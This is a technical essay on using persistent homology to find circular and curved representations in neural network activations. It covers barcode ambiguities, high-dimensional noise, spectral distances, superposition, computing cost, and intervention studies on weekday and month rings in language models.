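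Some first-layer neurons in the transformer with learnable attention also contained a term that depends directly on a + b, as the clock account predicts. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues regard this as a weak extra contribution from attention. They ran no interventions to measure how much this term matters, and Zhong and colleagues' experiment with isolated rings suggests that the two kinds of network make different errors. Matching Betti numbers can't determine how large a difference in computation must be to count as a different circuit.

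The setting was also very favourable. The networks had at most three layers and performed a single task, and the researchers knew from the task's symmetry which shapes to expect and how to separate the relevant neurons. They acknowledge that they studied only modular addition, and that interpreting large networks will require strategies that work across domains. A language model handles thousands of concepts at once, and for most of them nobody can write down the equivalent of the torus-to-circle map.

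### When the Betti numbers match

Different shapes can have the same complete set of Betti numbers. A torus has one component, two loops and one void, and so does a hollow sphere with two circles attached at a point. Ivshina, Anikeeva and Zhou (2025), in *Doughnut or Mickey Mouse?*, sampled points from both shapes and obtained barcodes with the same long bars.

The difference between a torus and two circles joined at a point would matter to a circuit researcher. On a torus, the two angles vary independently, so every pair of values has its own point. On the joined circles, one angle can change only while the other stays at a fixed value, so a network with that representation would have no point for most pairs. Plotting the circular coordinates of the two loops against each other may reveal the difference, because the plot fills a square for a torus and forms a cross for the joined circles.

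Cup-length gives a more formal test. The cup product multiplies the cocycles of two loops to give a number for each triangle:

(α ⌣ β)(abc) = α(ab) · β(bc)

On a torus, the product of the two loops corresponds to the surface around the void. For the sphere with two circles, the product is equivalent to zero, because no part of the surface involves both loops. Cup-length is the largest number of loops, voids or higher-dimensional holes whose product isn't equivalent to zero, so it is 2 for the torus and 1 for the other shape. Ivshina and colleagues calculated cup-length over a range of scales, as one would for a bar, and only the torus had an interval where it was 2.

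A well-known study of grid cells, which are neurons that are active at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves, found the bars of a torus in 24 of 27 groups of these cells in rats. A later check using cup-length confirmed a torus in 17 of the 27. In two of the other ten, the expected bars were all present, but the void appeared only after the longest-lasting loop had disappeared, so the bars didn't belong to one torus. The remaining eight had noisier barcodes, perhaps because of small numbers of cells or the choice of landmark points, and don't count as evidence against a torus. At the highest noise level in a test on artificial data, the method missed the torus in every trial with 150 landmarks but found it in 80% of trials with 250.

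The ambiguity is only a minor problem for the modular addition study, because four principal components of roughly equal size and the formula for the neurons also point to a torus. It would be a much bigger problem in a language model if the barcode were the only evidence.

### Counting characters without a barcode

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* shows how much researchers can learn about a language model without persistent homology. It examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. In one prompt, each line holds up to 50 characters and the current line has 42, so "tin" would fit as the next word but "aluminum" should go on a new line. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to keep track of the character count itself.

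The researchers began with a dictionary of sparse features similar to an SAE's. They drew an attribution graph, which traces how features raise or lower one another on a single prompt, and noticed features whose activity depended on the position in the line. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. A wider search found ten such features, which together covered the whole range. This suggested a continuous curve, so they averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages formed a coiled curve like a helix, and six principal components captured 95% of their variance.

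The curve has two ends because a character count doesn't wrap around, so persistent homology would give no reason to single it out from any other connected cloud. If two turns of the coil lay close together, the barcode might contain a loop that corresponds to nothing in the count. The researchers think the coiling is a compromise that keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable without using a separate dimension for each one. That explanation depends on the curve's bends and distances, which topology is designed to discard.

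They then checked that the model uses the curve. Removing the subspace that contains it harmed the model's predictions mainly where the next token was a line break. They also replaced the average activation for the true count with the average for another count. Making this change in only the six dimensions was enough to alter whether the model broke the line.

They then identified the attention heads that read the curve. An attention head compares two tokens by multiplying each token's activation by a separate matrix and taking the inner product of the results. The current token carries the character count, and the previous line break carries the line width. In the original activations, the directions for a count and the matching width had a cosine of about 0.25 at most. After one head's matrices were applied, the cosine was close to 1 for counts slightly below the width. The head therefore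 attends strongly to the previous line break when the line is nearly full. A randomly chosen head from the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

A single head of this kind can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, because its output is similar in both cases. Several heads with different offsets can, because their outputs add up to an evenly spaced curve for the number of characters left. Near its end, the model represents this number and the length of the next word in perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't.

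The researchers also traced how the model builds the count. The output of each important first-layer head lies almost on a straight line, and the curve appears only when these outputs are added. Five of these heads predicted the count with an R² of 0.93, and using eleven heads from the first two layers raised it to 0.97.

This account of the heads led to a new prediction. Some of the heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in listings of code changes. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the prompt about aluminum, the heads attended to it and the model no longer favoured a line break. The researchers tried 180 two-character strings. A line break remained the most likely prediction with most of them, and many of the most disruptive strings were related to code.

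The study thus includes the interventions and component tracing that persistent homology does not provide. It didn't need a barcode to supply an angle, because anyone can count the characters in a line once they know that the count matters. Discovering that it mattered was the hard part. The researchers first tried probes and activation patching without sparse features, and made little progress. They hadn't realised they needed to treat the count so far and the line width as separate quantities, and they didn't expect the model to store the width only at line breaks. A barcode probably would not have corrected either mistake, since someone has to choose which tokens to include before computing one.

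## The view that noise, superposition and cost defeat the method

A model could contain and use a ring even though the barcode of its activations has no long bar or takes too long to compute. The objections so far assume that the long bar would appear. But activations have thousands of coordinates, each activation combines many features, and the number of triangles grows with the cube of the number of points. Separating a feature from the rest of the activation before computing the barcode eases all three problems.

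### A circle in 4,096 dimensions

Suppose some points lie on a circle of radius 1 in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the length of an activation in Mistral 7B. Each coordinate of every point also has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. That is only a tenth of the radius, but the 4,096 perpendicular shifts together move each point by about 0.1 × √4,096 = 6.4, more than six times the radius. The stability theorem's guarantee that the weekday bar survives applies only if the points move by less than 0.27.

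Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023), in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, calculate what such noise does to distances. If two points are δ apart before the noise and Δ apart afterwards, then in d dimensions

mean of Δ² = δ² + 2σ²d

variance of Δ² = 8σ⁴d + 8σ²δ²

In the example, the noise adds about 82 to every squared distance, with a standard deviation of about 1.8. Without noise, the loop in a densely sampled circle of radius 1 appears near r = 0 and fills in at r = √3, so it persists over squared distances from about 0 to 3. The noise shifts that range to about 82 to 85. Even if we ignore the random variation, the loop then appears at about r = 9.05 and fills in at about r = 9.22, so the ratio of its end to its start is only 1.02.

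The bar for the seven weekdays ran from 0.87 to 1.95, and it now runs from about 9.09 to 9.26, a length of 0.17. The random variation in each distance is about 0.1, so chance loops can easily have bars of similar length.

Hiraoka, Imoto and colleagues (2024) prove in *Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams* that this happens in general. They fix the number of points and let the number of dimensions, d, grow. If the noise in each coordinate is independent with variance ν, every distance between points becomes √(2νd) plus a random amount that stays bounded, so the points end up almost equally far apart. A complex built on exactly equidistant points changes only once, from separate points to a solid body, and never contains a loop. Loops in the noisy data therefore come from small differences between the distances. Their bars stay bounded in length while the scales at which they start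 and end grow with √d, so the length of each bar becomes negligible compared with those scales.

The theorem fits small sets of concepts, such as the days of the week or the months, because they have far fewer points than dimensions. It fits less well for an SAE cluster that is active on a million tokens. But having more points doesn't by itself make straight-line distances more reliable, because noise affects the distance between each pair just as much.

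Damrich and colleagues measured how much noise the method can tolerate. They placed 1,000 points on known shapes in up to 50 dimensions, added noise, and scored each barcode by how clearly the expected bars stood out. For m expected holes, the score is

s = (p_m − p_{m+1}) / p_m

where p_m is the length of the m-th longest bar. A score near 1 means that the right number of bars is much longer than the rest. They set the score to zero if every bar ended at less than 1.25 times its start, which the circle in 4,096 dimensions would almost certainly fail.

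With straight-line distances, the score for a circle in 50 dimensions fell to zero when the noise reached about 0.2 per coordinate. With the noise fixed at 0.25, no persistent loop remained beyond about 30 dimensions. At both thresholds, the noise adds about 4 to each squared distance, which equals the square of the circle's diameter. In the 4,096-dimensional example, it adds twenty times as much.

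The reason for failure depends on the dimension. In a plane, noise pushes some points into the middle of the circle, and the hole fills in early. In 50 dimensions, hardly any points land in the middle, but noise pushes neighbours so far apart that the loop appears late. Existing remedies for stray points therefore didn't help. One of them, the distance-to-measure method, which penalises points far from their neighbours, failed at a lower noise level than straight-line distance.

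### Distances from random walks

Noise that adds about the same amount to every squared distance doesn't much change which points are closest. Damrich and colleagues use this fact to replace the table of distances:

1. They join each point to its k nearest neighbours, for example 15 or 100.
2. They imagine a walker who moves from point to point along randomly chosen edges.
3. They call two points close if the walker gets from one to the other and back quickly.
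4. They compute the barcode from these new distances in the usual way.

One distance of this kind is the effective resistance,

R(i, j) = (H_ij + H_ji) / V

where H_ij is the average number of steps from i to j, and V is twice the number of edges. The name comes from electricity, because R is also the resistance between two points if every edge is a wire of resistance 1. On large graphs R depends almost entirely on how many neighbours the two points have, so the researchers subtract a correction for this. A related measure, diffusion distance, compares where two walkers are likely to be after a fixed number of steps.

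If each weekday is joined only to its two neighbours, days k steps apart have a resistance of k(7 − k)/7 before the correction. The three distances are then 0.86, 1.43 and 1.71, and the loop lasts from 0.86 to 1.71. Noise in the straight-line distances doesn't change this bar as long as each day keeps the right neighbours. In 4,096 dimensions, noise often gives days the wrong neighbours, because the squared distances for one step and two steps differ by 1.7 and the noise varies by 1.8.

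A few wrong neighbours matter less when there are many points. Damrich and colleagues joined each of 1,000 points on a noisy circle to its 15 nearest neighbours, then added ten random edges. The shortest paths changed drastically because a single edge across the circle shortens the route between many pairs of points. The effective resistance hardly changed because it depends on all the routes between two points.

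A rough calculation suggests that these measures, which the researchers call spectral distances, could cope with the 4,096-dimensional circle if it had a thousand points. Only the random variation of 1.8 affects which points look like neighbours, because the 82 is added to every squared distance. Noise of 0.3 per coordinate in 50 dimensions produces the same variation. The benchmark went up to 0.35, and Damrich and colleagues describe spectral distances' performance on the circle as excellent. In their tests with up to 5,000 dimensions, spectral distances coped with more than ten times as many dimensions as straight-line distance before they failed too, so the example is probably near the limit.

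Spectral distances also gave the best results on two linked circles, on a circle squeezed almost into a figure eight, and on a sphere. The exception was a torus, where diffusion distance did poorly and effective resistance did only as well as straight-line distance. Both improved when the researchers sampled the torus more densely.

The real data were six datasets of gene activity in single cells, which is known to change in a cycle as cells divide. The clearest result came from 1,787 cells of a malaria parasite, with 5,156 genes measured in each. The researchers expected two loops, one for the parasite's replication in red blood cells and one for its transmission between mammals and mosquitoes. Persistent homology with an ordinary correlation distance didn't identify them correctly. With either of two spectral distances, effective resistance and diffusion distance, it found both loops, with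 scores above 0.9. Spectral distances scored higher than the other methods on all six datasets.

These results are encouraging, but only the malaria data had thousands of dimensions when the analysis began. Another set had 10 dimensions, produced by a trained model. Biologists had prepared the remaining four sets by selecting genes already associated with cell division and reducing the data to 20 principal components, which in effect isolated the relevant feature before the analysis.

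Damrich and colleagues chose the best settings for each dataset by comparing the results with the known answer, though spectral distances weren't very sensitive to the settings. For some methods, the most persistent loop was probably the wrong one, and they discovered this only by looking at it. They have no proof that spectral distances overcome high-dimensional noise, and they leave the search for unknown loops to future work.

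### Principal components and structured noise

Hiraoka and colleagues propose a different remedy, normalised principal component analysis, which keeps the first few principal components and rescales them to have equal variance. They prove that the difference between the resulting barcode and the true one stays bounded as the number of dimensions grows. Without the remedy, one measure of that difference grows without limit. But a bounded error may still be larger than the length of the bar a researcher is looking for. Their proof also shows that, for a fixed number of points, the barcode of the compressed data approaches the barcode of compressed noise as dimensions are added, so in enough dimensions it describes mostly noise.

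Damrich and colleagues tested the idea and found no consistent benefit from rescaling the components. Keeping too many components let the noise back in, and keeping too few destroyed the shape, so the analyst needs to know the right number in advance.

If the noise is evenly spread and there are plenty of points, even ordinary principal component analysis should work well. The circle in 4,096 dimensions has a variance of 0.5 along each of the two directions in its plane, while the noise has a variance of 0.01 in every direction. With a thousand points, the first two components would closely match the plane of the circle. In that plane the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 per coordinate, so the loop is easy to see.

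In a language model, however, the "noise" is mostly the other things the model represents at the same token, not measurement error, and it may be spread unevenly across directions. If the same total noise were confined to 50 directions, each would have a variance of about 0.82, more than either direction of the circle. Principal component analysis would then pick out the noise before the circle. The squared distances would also vary much more, with a standard deviation of about 16 instead of 1.8.

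Researchers who have labels can reduce the noise by averaging. David and Fomin averaged 36 activations for each weekday. If the noise in them were independent, averaging would reduce the amount it adds to each squared distance from 82 to 2.3. The weekday loop would then last from about 1.74 to 2.47, a ratio of 1.4, compared with 2.2 without noise. Such averaging may explain why small sets of labelled concepts can give clear barcodes in large models. It doesn't help researchers find a variable nobody has labelled, because they need to know which activations to average.

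### Adding one ring to another

Treating other features as noise also hides a problem specific to topology. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* models an activation as a sum of points on several manifolds,

x = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + … + f_k(m_k)

in which mᵢ is the current value of concept i, and fᵢ(mᵢ) is that value's place in activation space. Only the concepts active at the token contribute. The researchers don't claim that real networks follow the model exactly.

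Suppose one ring represents the day of the week and another the month, in perpendicular planes. If the day has angle u and the month has angle v, the activation is

x = (cos u, sin u, cos v, sin v)

Any day can occur with any month, so the possible activations form a torus, as the pairs of numbers did in modular addition. One of its two loops runs through the week and the other through the year. In general, k independent rings form a k-dimensional torus with k independent loops and k(k − 1)/2 independent voids. The planes needn't be perpendicular, as long as no direction in one is a combination of directions in the others.

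In principle the rings survive this addition. If the points are dense enough, each ring of radius 1 still contributes a loop that lasts until r = √3, or about 1.73. But two activations are close only if they agree on every active concept, since the squared distances add:

Δ² = δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_k²

Two random points on a circle of radius 1 have an average squared distance of 2. If each point has a position on ten such circles, the average is 20 and a typical distance is about 4.5. A thousand of these points, chosen at random, form about 500,000 pairs, of which only four or five would be closer than 1.73. A ring fills in once points 1.73 apart are connected, so too few points would be connected before then to form one. A grid with twelve positions on each circle would need 144 points for two circles and about 62 billion for ten.

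A larger sample wouldn't necessarily make the loops interpretable. On a torus with one circle for the week and one for the year, a path that goes once around both is also a loop, and it can replace either of the original two in a complete set. Software may return this combined loop, whose circular coordinate mixes the day with the month.

Tokens that lack a concept cause another difficulty. In the model above, an absent concept contributes nothing, so the token lies at the origin of that concept's plane. If the weekdays lie on a circle of radius 1 around the origin, a token with no weekday is at a distance of 1 from every day. The ring still closes at r = 0.87, but at r = 1 the central point joins all seven days and forms a solid triangle with each neighbouring pair. These triangles fill the hole, so a single token with no weekday, if it matches the weekday tokens in every other way, shortens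 the bar from 1.08 to 0.13.

A researcher who wants to find a ring therefore has to isolate it. If the concept is known, the easiest way is to use prompts that differ only in its value. Contributions that are the same in every prompt then cancel when one activation is subtracted from another, so they don't affect the distances between activations. The Goodfire researchers came close to this with the sentence templates they used to trace concepts in Llama-3.1-8B.

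For an unknown concept, the researcher needs a decomposition such as an SAE and a way to group its features. Choosing only the tokens at which the group is active also removes the points in the middle. Any mistakes in the grouping will carry over to the barcode, and mistakes are likely because SAEs tend to spread a manifold over many features. For example, if some month features are put in the weekday group, the rebuilt points will form part of a torus.

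Superposition is thus a strong argument against applying persistent homology directly to activations from mixed text, but a much weaker one against applying it to an isolated group of features. It also means that persistent homology can't replace sparse dictionaries in an unlabelled search, because they or an equivalent method must supply the point cloud.

### Counting triangles

Finding loops requires triangles, and every set of three points eventually forms one. In total, n points form n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triangles, which is about 1.7 × 10⁸ for 1,000 points and 1.7 × 10¹¹ for 10,000. The standard algorithm builds a matrix with a row for each edge and a column for each triangle, both in order of appearance. An entry is 1 if the edge belongs to the triangle. The algorithm adds earlier columns to later ones until no two nonzero columns have their lowest 1 in the same row. Each lowest 1 pairs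 an edge that creates a loop with the triangle that fills it.

Damrich and colleagues give the worst-case running time for holes of dimension q in n points as proportional to n^{3(q+1)}, which is n⁶ for loops and n⁹ for voids. Doubling the number of points could therefore multiply the time for loops by 64, though the increase is much smaller in practice. The table gives their running times on a single processor core.

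| Shape | Points | Noise | What they computed | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 1,000 | none | loops | 12 |
| Circle | 2,000 | none | loops | 117 |
| Circle | 1,000 | 0.35 | loops | 5 |
| Sphere | 1,000 | none | loops | 1.3 |
| Sphere | 1,000 | none | voids | about 4,700 |
| Sphere | 1,000 | 0.35 | voids | 258 |

Doubling the number of points on the circle made the computation take about ten times as long. At that rate, 10,000 points would take around six hours, if the computer had enough memory. Finding voids takes far more computation than finding loops, so a search for spheres or a full test for a torus would need smaller point clouds. Calculating effective resistance added only about 0.2 seconds for 1,000 points.

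These timings come from Ripser, which is fast mainly because it avoids unnecessary work. In the weekday example, the matrix has 21 rows and 35 columns. Only 15 of the 35 triangles fill a loop, and 14 of those loops vanish at the scale where they appear. Ripser creates columns only when it needs them and skips many that it can identify in advance as contributing nothing. The GPU version in *GPU-Accelerated Computation of Vietoris-Rips Persistence Barcodes* does part of this work in parallel.

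*Delaunay-Rips filtration* (2025) cites several other approaches, including giotto-ph, a high-performance Python library, and a reduced complex for finding loops. Another approach thins out the complex as r grows, which introduces a small error in the barcode. The size of this sparse complex can grow linearly with the number of points, but the constant factor rises steeply with the dimension of the data. Graf, Pellizzoni and colleagues (2025) write in *The Flood Complex* that sparse complexes are often still too large for big point clouds.

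Graf and colleagues' method can find topological structure, including voids, in several million points, but they demonstrated this on three-dimensional data, so it would be of little immediate use for activations with 4,096 coordinates. It could be useful after a researcher has isolated a feature, since the points rebuilt from that feature may need only a few dimensions.

### What cost rules out

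Studies of language models have mostly used clouds small enough for any of these programs. Malhotra and colleagues used 160-point samples, which have about 670,000 triangles each, and did all their work, including the fine-tuning, on a single desktop-class Apple computer. They drew 64 samples to estimate how much the results depend on the choice of prompts, not to save time, since the samples have about 43 million triangles in total and the full cloud of 250 points has 2.6 million. Fay and colleagues' samples are much larger, with 4,096 points and more than 11 billion possible triangles each.

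SAEs can handle far more data. The Goodfire researchers trained theirs on 500 million tokens. A Vietoris–Rips complex with that many points could have 2 × 10²⁵ triangles, and even the list of pairwise distances would have more than 10¹⁷ entries. An SAE processes each activation separately, so its training time grows in proportion to the number of tokens. Better software is unlikely to make it practical to compute a single barcode of the same data, which supports Sekuloski and colleagues' concern about large sets of activations.

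Random subsampling reduces the computation but discards rare concepts. If a weekday occurs once in a thousand tokens, a random sample of 1,000 activations will contain about one weekday. Damrich and colleagues suggest computing spectral distances on a larger set before subsampling, so the distances still reflect the points left out. This helps when the sample covers the whole shape, but a single weekday activation does not cover it.

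Sampling from groups that an SAE has already found takes much less computation. With 1,000 points from each of Engels and colleagues' roughly 2,700 clusters for Mistral 7B, and 12 seconds per barcode, computing all the barcodes would take about nine hours on one core. Recording the activations and training the SAE took about 96 hours on a GPU. Adding 100 random comparison clouds for every cluster would raise the total for the barcodes to about 930 hours on one core, or 15 hours on 64 cores.

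Computing time therefore explains why nobody computes a barcode for a whole corpus, but not why researchers inspect clusters by eye instead of screening them for loops. The calculation leaves out the time researchers need to choose a distance, build suitable null models and check any loops they find, which may well deter them more than the computing time.

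## Whether a ring of points means the model computes on a circle

Suppose a researcher has isolated a feature, run the computation and found a loop that no null model reproduces. The finding is more useful if the model computes with the loop, for example by rotating Monday's angle by three sevenths of a circle to reach Thursday, than if it keeps the days in a ring but does its arithmetic some other way. The weekday ring is the best test case because several teams have intervened on it and their results don't all agree.

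### Moving a day around the circle

Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems such as finding the day two days from Monday, using every weekday and offsets of one to seven days. Mistral answered 31 of the 49 problems correctly and Llama answered 29. On a similar set of 144 problems about months, Mistral answered 125 correctly and Llama answered 143.

The researchers then changed the model's representation of the day. They reduced the activations at the weekday's token to five principal components and fitted a linear map from these to a circle on which each day has its own angle. To turn Monday into Friday, they set the activation's position in the circle's plane to Friday's point on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts. The only information left about the day at that token was a position in two dimensions. In the early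 layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation from a prompt about Friday. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the prompt's final token.

The intervention also worked in the plane that the search through SAE clusters had found at layer 8 of Mistral. The researchers measured its effect by subtracting the new answer's score from the original answer's, so a more negative number means a stronger effect. The average was −2.01 in the SAE plane and −2.58 in the plane fitted with labels. When they used the same two planes at layer 6, the SAE plane gave −2.32 and the fitted one 0.03. So a plane found without labels can be good enough to intervene on, although the researchers still needed labels to know which angle represented Friday.

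These results are good evidence that the model reads the day from the activation's position in the plane, but they don't show that it adds angles. Engels and colleagues also tried points throughout the plane, from the centre out to twice the circle's radius, and concluded that Mistral encodes the day in the angle. But a later layer could simply compare the activation with seven directions, one for each day, and choose the best match. This lookup would divide the plane into seven wedges, so the answer would still depend on the angle and not on the radius. Rotating Monday's point by one seventh of a circle can't separate the two explanations either, because the result is Tuesday's point.

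A model can represent days and months in a ring without being able to do arithmetic with them. GPT-2 small's representations of both lie on circles, yet it solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems and 10 of the 144 month problems, about as many as it would have by guessing.

### Steering along a curve at a late layer

If the model treats the ring as a continuous scale, the positions between the days should matter too. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested this at layer 28 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. For each answer, they averaged the final-token activations across all problems with that answer, then fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. Position on the curve therefore represents the day the model is about to name, not the day in the question.

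They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. For each answer, they took the list p of probabilities that the model gave to the seven days and to everything else, and measured the distance between two lists as

d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2

The outputs also formed a ring in calendar order, because the model puts most of the probability on one day and much of the rest on that day's neighbours.

To steer from one day to another, the researchers replaced the activation with 50 points along the first curve. Probability moved smoothly through the days in between, for instance from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. When they moved along a straight line instead, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle an unrelated token was sometimes more likely than any day. They scored each path by how far its outputs were from the curve of normal outputs. For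 weekdays the score was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the line, and for months it was 0.36 and 1.09. They also searched for activations that would make the outputs follow the curve of normal outputs. The resulting paths were closer to the activation curve than straight lines were. For weekdays, the R² was 0.77 for these paths and 0.42 for straight lines.

This is strong evidence for steering along curves. It is weaker evidence for the value of a loop, because following the curve had the same advantage for letters of the alphabet and people's ages, which form open curves with no hole. The experiments also intervene close to the output, where an activation halfway between Tuesday's and Wednesday's may give a mixture of the two answers because few layers remain to process it. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that all their experiments manipulate the output directly, not an intermediate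 step in the model's reasoning.

### Seven states with little between them

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved the intervention to layer 2, which left most of the network to process the result. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, using 20 sentence templates such as "On Monday, she missed her train" with all seven days. They fitted a closed curve σ through the seven average activations at the weekday's token, much as Wurgaft and colleagues had. To steer a sentence about day s to position u on the curve, they replaced its activation a with

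x = a + σ(u) − c_s

where c_s is the average activation for day s. They then measured how the activation at the end of the sentence changed at layer 28 in the first two models and at layer 42 in GPT-2 XL.

In Llama, moving equal distances around the curve had very unequal effects. The late activations and the outputs hardly changed near each weekday and changed quickly in between, like a staircase with seven steps. This contrast grew from layer to layer. Steering at layer 28 gave a much smoother response, in line with the earlier result. The researchers used ordinary sentences because they suspected that arithmetic prompts might create steps by forcing the model to name a day. Together, the seven day names had about 2% of the next-token probability at the end of these sentences, compared with 74% after the arithmetic prompts. The steps also appeared when the researchers repeated the layer-2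 test on the arithmetic prompts.

They also calculated how strongly the late activation responds to a tiny change at layer 2, for 56 angles around the ring and 17 distances from its centre. In Llama, sensitivity was lowest at the seven days, and these low regions extended inwards and outwards from the ring like the spokes of a wheel. The table gives the sensitivity between the days divided by the sensitivity at the days, so 1 means no difference.

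| Direction of the nudge | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random direction perpendicular to the ring | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The effect is large only for nudges around the ring, and in GPT-2 XL it barely exists in any other direction. In Llama, some of the effect comes from the scores for the day names. When the researchers excluded those names from the output, the seven peaks shrank but remained. They read low sensitivity as a sign that the model normally produces activations in that region, because earlier work had found that ordinary activations tend to sit on plateaus of low sensitivity. They caution that nobody yet understands what causes these plateaus or how reliable a sign they are.

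Engels and colleagues noticed that "very early" shifts Monday's activation towards Sunday and "very late" shifts it towards Tuesday. This suggested that the ring might represent time continuously, with times of day on the arcs between the days, although they also noted that the days otherwise cluster at the corners of a heptagon. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shifts with explicit clock times, but the largest was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Weather phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Changing the clock time moved the activation almost entirely perpendicular to the ring.

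Steering experiments led to the same conclusion. In sentences that end just before the model names an hour, moving the weekday's activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours (about a minute). An equally large move along the "late minus early" direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours.

The arcs might instead represent uncertainty between two days. The researchers tested this with 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", and repeated the test with other wordings. Less certain sentences had activations closer to the centre, along one day's spoke. When the sentence favoured the second day, the activation was usually on that day's spoke. For days two or three apart, the activations formed two groups with little between them, but for neighbouring days the spokes were too close together for the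 groups to separate cleanly.

For a broader search, Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 excerpts of web text, each 16 tokens long and ending in the name of a day. They used about a third to fit the plane of the ring and projected the other 32,799 onto it. At first the arcs between days looked well populated, because the typical scatter within a day was 0.65 of the ring's radius, not much less than the 0.90 between neighbouring days. They then replaced the final day in every excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions. The scatter fell to 0.23, leaving seven separate clusters, because the preceding text had mostly shifted the whole ring sideways without turning it.

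The search was incomplete because it covered only excerpts that end in one of the seven day names. In Mistral's SAE plot, "weekend" sits between Saturday and Sunday, so at least one of the arcs between days may contain something meaningful. Gupta and colleagues also point out that weekdays are discrete, and that a continuous concept such as colour might behave differently.

A model could do arithmetic on a ring even if the ring consists of seven isolated states, since the rings in the modular-addition networks also consist of separate points. To find out whether a language model adds angles, researchers have to examine how it performs the addition.

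### Adding months as ordinary numbers

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, traced how Llama-3.1-8B works out which month comes six months after August. They found that it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The months form a circle at the token "August". But the model combines the month with the offset at the prompt's final token, in layer 18, and the researchers couldn't reliably detect a circle of answers at that token until layers 22 to 25.

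To locate the addition, they trained small subspaces of the activation to carry one quantity each, such as the month in the question. They tested each subspace by copying its contents from another prompt and checking whether the answer changed as predicted. Just before the layer's MLP (its block of neurons), they could swap the month or the offset separately with more than 95% accuracy. Just after it, success at swapping the month dropped by about 80 percentage points, but they could now swap the answer. This suggests that the MLP performs the addition.

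They then transplanted activations between month problems and plain sums. Copying the relevant subspace from "6+8=" into any month problem tended to produce February, about as often as the model solves month problems unaided. Copying it from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum tended to produce 14 and sometimes, for unclear reasons, 114, but never a month. Problems whose sums are 3 and 15 both have the answer March, so a model that computed on a circle of months would represent them identically, but they gave different numbers after the transplant.

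The model's mistakes also fit this account. If the model computed on a circle, going past December would be no harder than any other step. But Llama-3.1-8B solved every month problem whose sum was at most 12, and only 55% of those that ran into a new year. For weekdays, its accuracy fell from 95% to 65%.

The model does use circles to add, but different ones. It represents a number n at the angle 2πn/T on several circles at once, with T equal to 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP, about 0.2% of its total, which fall into groups that each write to one of these circles. Switching off the 28 cut accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in the MLP cut it only to 86%. Moving the activation around the number circles also changed the answers to calendar problems as predicted, but the researchers had to enlarge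 the circles tenfold, which suggests that other features contribute.

Engels and colleagues' interventions are compatible with this account. They changed the day at its own token, before the addition, and a model that converts Friday to 5 first needs a representation of Friday. The ring can therefore be part of the circuit by storing the day, even if the model adds elsewhere. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only forward addition, and they didn't work out how the model converts 14 to February, so the calendar ring could still play a part in that last step.

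### What a barcode could distinguish

None of these studies includes a barcode, but we can work out by reasoning alone what one would contain for idealised points.

Two sets of 700 activations, 100 for each day of the week, could both form a ring of radius 1. In the first set, every activation lies within 0.1 of its day's ideal point on the ring, so there are seven tight clusters. In the second, the activations are evenly spaced around the ring. The stability theorem gives the ranges for the clusters, because their points are the seven ideal points moved by at most 0.1.

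| | Seven clusters | Filled ring | Seven averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short H0 bars | 693, ending by 0.2 | 699, ending at 0.009 | none |
| Long H0 bars that end | six, ending between 0.67 and 1.07 | none | six, ending at 0.87 |
| Loop appears | between 0.67 and 1.07 | 0.009 | 0.87 |
| Loop vanishes | between 1.75 and 2.15 | 1.73 | 1.95 |

Both clouds have one long H1 bar, but only the clusters have six long H0 bars, and their loop starts later. If the points on the filled ring fell at random instead, the largest gap would be about 0.06, and the loop would still appear at less than a tenth of the scale at which it appears in the clusters.

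The comparison fails if the researcher first averages the activations for each day. On the filled ring, averaging the points nearest to each day gives seven points on a circle of radius 0.97. Their barcode is the one in the last column, shrunk by 3%. Barcodes of seven or twelve averages, like those of David and Fomin, therefore can't show whether anything lies between the concepts.

Real activations are much messier than the idealised clusters. In the web excerpts, the scatter is 0.65. If it were normally distributed and equal in both directions of the plane, about 1% of the points, or some 300, would lie within 0.2 of the centre. The hole would probably fill in early, and the barcode would show neither a ring nor seven clusters. Subtracting the average of the seven versions reduces the scatter to 0.23, but creating those versions requires knowing that the variable is the day of the week.

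Even then, around 90 of each day's 32,799 points would lie more than halfway towards a given neighbouring cluster. A few such points are enough to join two clusters at a small scale, which would shorten the long H0 bars and make the loop appear early, as it does on a filled ring. To prevent this, the researcher would have to keep only the points in dense regions, as Carlsson's team did with the weights of VGG16. Anyone who already has the plane could more easily plot a histogram of the angles and look for seven peaks.

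Neither barcode would show whether the model uses the ring. In Llama-3.1-8B, the representations of the months at the token "August" could produce a long H1 bar even though the model adds 6 and 8 at a different token, using circles with other periods.

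## Whether persistence can find circular variables nobody labelled

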